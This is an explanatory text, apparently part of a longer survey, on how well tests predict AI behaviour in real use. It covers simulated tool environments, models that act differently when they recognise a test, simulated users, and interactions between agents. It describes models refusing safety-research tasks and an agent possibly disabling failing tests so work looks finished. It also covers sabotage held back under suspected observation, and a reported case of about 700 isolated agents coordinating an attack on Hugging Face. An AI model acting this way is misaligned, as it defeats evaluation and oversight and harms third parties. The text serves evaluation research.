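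### Imitating a software agent's tools

A recorded run of a coding agent may contain hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems could let it delete data or leak secrets during the test, which are the harms the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the response to each tool call in their deployment simulation for coding agents. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees for which the complete state of the code was available.

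A model that had only the agent's command would have to invent most of the response. Williams and colleagues gave it four sources of information:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded response. It can adapt that response for a similar call, and also reproduce temporary failures, such as a lost connection.
- **The code at the right commit.** A container holds the version of the code that existed at the time, including files not yet saved to the project's history. The simulator can run commands there if they don't need the network or other outside systems.
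- **Past tool calls.** A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations shows what a particular tool usually returns.
- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look up information in real network services without changing anything.

Suppose the old agent ran one test file and the new agent runs a different one. The recorded run doesn't contain the new test's result, but the simulator can run the test in the container. If the new agent deletes a record from an online database, the simulator can look up the record but can't delete it. It has to write a plausible confirmation and treat the record as deleted from then on, even though the real service still returns it.

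Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original run becomes less useful as the new agent's path moves away from the old one. The tool responses are therefore likely to be least reliable when the new model behaves most differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

To test realism, the researchers gave a judge based on GPT-5.4 the beginning of a run and two continuations in random order. GPT-5.4 produced the real continuation with real tools, and GPT-5.5 produced the other with simulated tools. The judge had to pick the real one, so it would choose the simulated one half the time if it couldn't tell them apart. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Each aid that they tested separately also helped.

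A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is realistic or that the judge is poor at spotting differences. Williams and colleagues tried to avoid the second by improving the judge's and the simulator's instructions in turn, over eight rounds. But the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared some blind spots.

Even if a perfect judge finds a simulated response realistic, the real tool might have responded differently. A message that all tests passed can look as genuine as one that a test failed. If the simulation reports that all tests passed when one would really have failed, the agent has no reason to disable that test, though it might have done so in the real environment to make the code seem finished.

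Small differences in how often something happens are also hard to detect by comparing pairs. Suppose 5% of real continuations and 1% of simulated ones include a failed tool call, and they are otherwise indistinguishable. A judge's best strategy is to pick the continuation with the failure as the real one when only one has it, and guess otherwise. It would still choose the simulated continuation in 48% of pairs, close to the ideal 50%. But if the agent misbehaves only after failed calls, the forecast rate of misbehaviour would be a fifth of the true rate. This is a realistic concern, because Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

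Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct test. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs with simulated tools, the rates in each category were similar to those in real internal use. This check is easier than a real forecast, as it is when a chat model replays its own conversations, because the model often repeats its earlier calls and the original run supplies good answers for them. For GPT-5.5, the study gives only predicted rates. The later forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched the rates in employees' real use, which is better evidence that simulated tools can predict how misbehaviour changes between models.

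## When a model can tell a test from real use

An unrealistic replay can also mislead by giving the model cues that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, the source environment itself affects the recorded behaviour. The rate measured in the test can then differ from the rate in real use, even if the questions match perfectly.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it takes for tests and in 2% of all other cases. It takes 99% of tests and 5% of real uses for tests. If q is the share of cases it takes for tests, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

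rate = q × 0.1% + (1 − q) × 2%

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases the model takes for tests | 99% | 5% |
| Misbehaviour in those cases, as a share of all cases | 0.099% | 0.005% |
| Misbehaviour in the other cases, as a share of all cases | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| Total | 0.12% | 1.9% |

The test result is too low by a factor of 16, and more test questions would only give a more precise estimate of 0.12%. The gap is the product of two differences:

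(0.99 − 0.05) × (2% − 0.1%) = 1.8 percentage points

If either difference is zero, the gap is also zero. A model that recognises every test therefore causes no error if it behaves the same way in both settings.

The model in this example resembles the two-line program that checks the number of processors, except that it branches on whether the input looks like a test. A developer who knew which test cases the model classified as real use could correct the result. There would be 1,000 such cases in 100,000, and about 20 would show misbehaviour, which gives the 2% rate. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula would then combine this rate with the rate for the other cases, in the proportions found in real use. But current measurements are not good enough to show how the model classified each case.

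### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates awareness that a model states in its reasoning from awareness that it doesn't state. Researchers can measure awareness by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test, or by searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also change whether the model takes the situation for a test and see whether its behaviour changes, which matters for prediction because awareness makes a prediction wrong only if it changes what the model does.

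*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports an early measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use. According to the summary in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), leading models could classify transcripts better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 37 open models and 500 chat transcripts. Each model's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for Needham and colleagues' human baseline. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, and ten times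 as many parameters added about 0.07.

Some of these models were mainly recognising the prompt's format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which benchmark-style and casual wording each appeared in both tests and real use. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model that had scored 0.676 on the chat transcripts fell to 0.508. A model that relies on format would mistake a real user's neatly formatted exam question for a test.

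Williams and colleagues applied several measures to GPT-5.2 in the deployment simulation study. They got the classification figures by having a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 label each finished transcript as coming from a test or not. Other automated monitors searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how its work would be overseen or graded.

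| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench programming problems | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
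| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On each traditional test, including two private ones, the classifier labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

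Nearly every transcript from the mathematics problems was recognisable as a test, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in fewer than 2% of them. The classification rate shows that a model looking for signs of a test could find them, but it does not show whether the model uses those signs while it works.

With the misbehaviour rates from the example, if the model takes a replay for a test 5.12% of the time, the replay would predict a rate of 1.903%. The rate in real use would be 1.898%, so recognition would hardly affect the forecast. However, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations here, so these figures don't show whether a new model would notice that its predecessor had written the earlier replies. An average over all conversations could also hide a small group that is easy to recognise as tests, such as those with implausible tool responses.

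Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the model stated awareness of being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In those tests the model sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which the report suggests may help it resist. A count of stated awareness can therefore include remarks about the user's intent as well as remarks about being tested.

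A model's not mentioning that it is being tested is also weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction in the internal activations of six open models that separates test prompts from real ones. In every model, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge found signs of awareness, even weak ones, in no more than 6.1% of any model's replies. Across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the internal signal and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better.

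This means a developer can't reliably use either measure to identify which test cases the model classified as real use. But the test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from WildChat, so the internal signal may partly reflect format, as many of Nayan and colleagues' classifications did. The result therefore doesn't show that the models recognized the tests without saying so.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

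A model can recognise a test from the task, such as a request to make another AI system less inclined to preserve itself, or from its surroundings, such as a tool that returns an obviously invented file. Either cue may raise suspicion even when the rest of the test is realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these two kinds of cue in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

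They wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Their test software builds on Petri. One model plays the user and writes the tool responses, and the software imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Souly and colleagues collected three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff using Claude Code | Ordinary work | Real |
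| Summaries of the same work, run again in the test software | Ordinary work | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Invented research with an opportunity for sabotage | Simulated |

The first two sets have the same kinds of task, so a model that can tell them apart must be using cues in the environment. If it can't tell them apart but still recognises the sabotage tests, it must be relying mainly on cues in the task.

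Most models picked out the simulated transcript less than half the time when shown one from each of the first two sets. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models were much better at distinguishing the sabotage tests from real work, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and sensitive subject. The new software therefore seems to have removed most of the cues in the environment but not those in the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of sabotage transcripts, it found the new version less test-like than the original Petri 74% of the time.

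Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts, but each judging model had written its own simulated ones. For judges other than Sonnet 4.5, a difference in writing style could therefore have made the judgement easier or harder.

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked. Across all scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Many of these remarks only raised the possibility, and the model often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 made none, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

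The number of remarks about testing also depends on which versions of a conversation are counted. When a model mentions a test, the software can return to an earlier point and try a different approach, so the final version tends to contain fewer of these remarks than the average over all versions.

Cues in the task don't necessarily make a prediction wrong. If real users give a model the same tasks, it will be just as likely to treat them as tests, and the first difference in the formula will be zero. Souly and colleagues think models probably don't yet do many of these high-stakes tasks in real use, so there is little real behaviour to compare with test behaviour.

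They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although Sonnet 4.5 and the preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. But a model that sabotages work only when it is highly confident it won't be caught could have passed, because even a mild suspicion that it was being tested would be enough to stop it.

Two other studies suggest that a realistic setting isn't enough to stop a model from suspecting a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told they were in real use still put the probability of being in a test at 15% to 55%. Text in the style of AI researchers raised the probability by a further 13% to 27%. Researchers usually write the tests, so their style may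 be a cue even when the task and tools are realistic.

### Experiments that change the belief

Models often behave more safely when their output describes the situation as a test, but this alone doesn't show that awareness of the test changed their behaviour. Models are more likely to treat openly harmful requests as tests, and they would refuse many of these requests anyway. Researchers therefore keep the request the same and try to change the model's belief, meaning whatever internal state makes it treat an input as a test.

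Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists an experiment in which the company inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Sonnet 4.5 had become more aware of tests during the later stages of training, and suppressing that awareness sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses. In one case discussed in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model's remarks about being tested fell sharply and its misaligned behaviour rose, bringing the results closer to those of the older Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the newer model's apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

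The effect was smaller in a later model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the same kind of intervention led to "modest increases" in some forms of misaligned behaviour.

Changing a model's activations may affect more than its belief about being tested. Heidari and colleagues found that strong interventions sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty replies. A weaker intervention might leave the replies readable but still damage the model's judgement, and this damage could cause some of the extra misbehaviour.

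Changing the prompt avoids this problem, but the results can be hard to interpret. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different descriptions of the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original form. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered this to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. For individual models, compliance fell by as much as 44 percentage points. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points.

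These effects are large, but evaluation awareness may not be the cause. Compliance fell by similar amounts whether a model was told that it was being tested or that the situation was real. If believing it is being tested makes a model more careful, the second statement should have raised compliance. Perhaps either statement makes a model take the request more seriously. Of the 140 combinations of model and description, 21 showed a statistically significant effect when a language model graded the replies, but only one did with keyword grading.

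The type of test a model suspects also seems to matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates a model's remarks that the user is testing its abilities from remarks that the user is testing its limits. In its experiments with Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with remarks about abilities than with remarks about limits. Much of this difference probably comes from the requests that prompt each remark. In the cleanest comparison, between continuations with and without the remark, a remark about limits raised refusals by only 3.9 points. A remark about abilities raised them by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

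Other studies have found little effect in most models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared models' compliance when they thought they were being observed with their compliance when they did not. Compliance differed by more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour.

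The results are compatible if a few models change their behaviour a lot and most hardly change. An average over many models then may not predict how a new one will behave, so the developer has to measure the effect again for each release. A difference of less than one percentage point can also matter a great deal for rare misbehaviour. An increase of 0.1 points would be hard to detect in most of these experiments, but it would add 100 incidents per 100,000 replies, which is more than GPT-5.4's observed rate of harassment.

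The problem may also grow with further training. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* cites research by Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of an open model. The second version had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and said it was being tested about twice as often. The same research found that this stated awareness made models look safer in tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

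A developer who can't measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour can still try to make the test hard to tell from real use. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, and that Anthropic responded by relying on pilot use inside the company and on simulated environments it believed the model could not distinguish from real use. Pilot use has no simulated environment to recognise, but the mix of inputs still changes because employees make different requests from customers.

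## When users and other agents respond to the system

A model can behave in use exactly as it did in testing and still give worse results than the tests predicted, because the result also depends on what people tell the model and what they do with its answers.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this for medical advice in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. One group got help from GPT-4o, one from Llama 3 and one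 from Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version of the trial in which a language model played the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
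| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | better than people using the models | about the same as people using the models |

The models alone named a relevant condition nearly every time. But people in the control group, who didn't consult the models, did better than people who did. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

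Part of the drop in accuracy happened during the conversations. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. Participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions, since 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those in participants' final answers.

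Neither of the usual tests, benchmark questions and simulated patients, predicted how well people would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it got less than 20% right, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients chose the right action 30 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 6 to 10 points more often. Even that relationship was uncertain, and simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no relationship to real people's.

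The three models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer ones would do better with real users or only widen the gap. The participants weren't ill, and the models tested alone had the advantage of a complete description written by doctors. Real patients don't supply such a description, which is one reason accuracy on complete descriptions is a poor predictor of how a model will perform with them.

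In a University of Oxford statement (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. But developers can't easily recruit 1,300 people for every new model, so many interactive tests use simulated users.

### How simulated users differ from people

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, a model plays the customer, following instructions that describe the customer's goal and circumstances. The agent doesn't see these instructions, but it has the company's rules, a database and tools for changing it. The two exchange messages, and a program then checks whether the agent has left the database in the correct state and given the customer the required information. In a later version, τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also use tools, for example to turn off airplane mode on a phone.

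In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate across 375 tasks ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the customer model. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. One opened with a name and phone number, so the agent did not have to ask who was calling. This hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations it saved the agent about one tool call on average. An agent that is bad at asking questions could therefore score as well as one that is good at it.

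A simulated customer can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real one. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were too polite, gave too much detail and rarely got angry. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

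It is hard to correct these habits by rewriting the simulator's instructions. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, new instructions based on the findings made some habits more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

The benchmark's definition of success caused a separate problem, which even a perfect simulated customer would not fix. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes.

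An average can also look accurate because errors cancel. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With participants in the US, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, less than 5 points lower. But it succeeded with these participants 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

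Part of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they compared with people. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. This sorting doesn't affect the gaps between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated success rate could be right for both groups.

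In both comparisons, the participants were playing a customer from written instructions. People with their own money at stake might behave differently again.

### Whether the ranking of agents survives

These studies mostly used one agent each, so they don't show whether simulated users can rank several agents. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine agents that help people make things such as web apps and games. They took 351 real sessions and had six simulators play the original users with new agents. They ranked the agents by the simulators' reactions and compared this with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

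Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best simulator had a τ of 0.67, and one based on Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.44. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulators ordered 30 and 26 pairs correctly. Guessing would get 18 right on average. The reference ranking is imperfect because an AI judge decided whether each user's reaction was favourable.

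The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier study of simulated users. The researchers' own Sonnet 5 simulator resembled real users more closely, both as a population and session by session, but ranked the agents less accurately. Realism on those measures therefore does not guarantee a good ranking.

Simulated users that approve work too easily can hide differences between agents. In one example from the same study, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent made the image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

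Simulated users' rankings are also only partly reliable on other kinds of task. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how models handle users' emotions, rankings from two simulators correlated with people's choices at 0.82 and 0.70, but the two models people ranked highest were in the middle of the simulated rankings. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulated user ranked one search system 10th of 14, while expert judgments ranked it third. Among the six systems closest in quality, the correlation (τ) between simulated and expert rankings was 0.33 for one year's systems and 0.87 for the next year's.

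Scores can be wrong even when the ranking of systems is stable. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) found that using a leading general-purpose model as the simulated user barely changed the order of 12 systems but raised all their scores.

Simulated users are more useful for ruling out clearly weak agents than for choosing between agents that perform similarly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

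### When a release changes what people ask

A simulated user usually starts with a goal that someone wrote or took from an old session, but people's goals may change after a release. If a new model handles longer tasks well, people will give it longer tasks. Similarly, a video player's choices affect the download speeds it records. Replaying single replies to old conversations can't show this feedback.

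In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe this by making the distribution of data depend on the model in use. They write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The model's expected loss in use is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case the model receives and ℓ is the loss on that case. A test on old logs draws Z from D(θ_old) instead, so it measures how well the new model would perform if people still behaved as they did with the old one.

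Suppose a developer tunes an assistant for tasks of θ steps, and users respond by sending tasks that average 4 + 0.5θ steps. The first version has θ = 4, so users' tasks average 6 steps. The developer retrains the assistant for 6 steps, and the average rises to 7. With further retraining it rises to 7.5, then 7.75, and approaches 8. At 8, retraining changes nothing, because an assistant tuned for 8 steps receives tasks that average 8 steps. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

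If users respond more strongly, say with an average of 4 + 1.5θ, retraining never settles. Starting again from θ = 4, the average goes to 10, then 19, then 32.5.

The general condition for repeated retraining to settle is

ε < γ / β

The number ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model. In the example, it is 0.5 or 1.5. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the model or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is why the distance falls from 4 to 2 to 1 when ε is 0.5.

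This guarantee doesn't directly cover large language models, because their loss doesn't have such a simple shape. A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. If assistants fail more often on long tasks, a version that encouraged people to split their work into shorter tasks might do better overall, but retraining on each new log wouldn't necessarily produce that version.

Old logs can't show how strongly users will respond. In the example, the first log contains tasks averaging 6 steps under a model with θ = 4. That fits all three of these rules:

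| How users might respond | Average under the old model, θ = 4 | Average under the new model, θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 steps | 6 | 6 |
| 4 + 0.5θ | 6 | 7 |
| 1.5θ | 6 | 9 |

Giving the new model to a random group of users would distinguish the rules, at least for their immediate response, but a larger log wouldn't. If people take months to discover what a model can do, or learn it from each other, a two-week trial will miss part of the change.

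### Why testing each agent alone isn't enough

Other AI agents can respond to a system too, and agents can behave differently together than they do separately. Suppose two agents share an account containing €100, and each has to pay an €80 bill if there is enough money. Each agent checks the balance and pays correctly every time it runs alone. When they run together, both may check before either pays, leaving the account €60 overdrawn. Another version of the agent might cancel its payment if the balance changes after the check. It would score the same when run alone but avoid the overdraft.

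The accuracy of a group also can't be predicted from the accuracy of each agent alone. Suppose three agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the group gives the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the group is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right 80% of the time. If no two are ever wrong on the same question, it is always right, but if exactly two are wrong whenever any agent is, it is right only 70% of the time. Testing each agent separately gives 80% in every case. A developer can learn how the mistakes overlap by giving all three agents the same questions, but this doesn't show how they would influence each other in a discussion.

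In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods rely on the assumption that results for components carry over to the whole system. They argue that agents weaken this assumption, partly because individually valid outputs can conflict when combined. The system also includes its human operators, who can have less time to notice a failure before it has consequences because agents that delegate work to each other can act faster.

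The way an agent achieves a result can also affect what others do next. Cherep and colleagues describe two negotiators who get the same discount, one through persuasion and the other through threats. A test that scores only the discount would rate them equally, but the other side might refuse to deal again with the negotiator who made threats.

### Predicting which arrangement will work best

Testing the group directly avoids these problems, but there are many possible groups to test. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues therefore tried to predict which arrangement of agents would do best on a given task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that work independently, agents that report to a coordinator, agents that discuss the task with each other, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 combinations of arrangement,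 model and task on four benchmarks, which covered financial analysis, web research, planning and office work.

No arrangement of agents was best on every task. A group with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can divide the work. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

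The researchers fitted a statistical model to these results, using properties of the task and the agents and measurements of coordination, such as how much extra work coordination took and how far errors spread. For combinations left out of the fitting, the model picked the best of five arrangements 87% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random.

It predicted scores much less accurately, with a cross-validated R² of 0.513, which means it explained only about half of the variation in performance. As with the parallel programs, picking the best option was easier than predicting how well it would do. The result comes from only four benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about very different kinds of work. The coordination measurements come from running groups of agents, so a developer with a new group would need some trial runs first. The study predicted success on assigned tasks and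 did not predict whether agents would do something together that nobody had assigned.

METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cyber evaluation in July, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This one incident shows that agents can coordinate attacks, so a forecast that treats them as separate can miss an important possibility. It doesn't show that tests of single agents would have given no warning, since that would require comparing a forecast made beforehand with what happened.

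It is also weak evidence of how often such attacks will happen. The 700 agents were exchanging messages, so they weren't independent trials, and the attack counts as one event for estimating a rate. Even if someone knew how many similar evaluations had run without an attack, a single event would be compatible with rates that differ by a factor of about 200.
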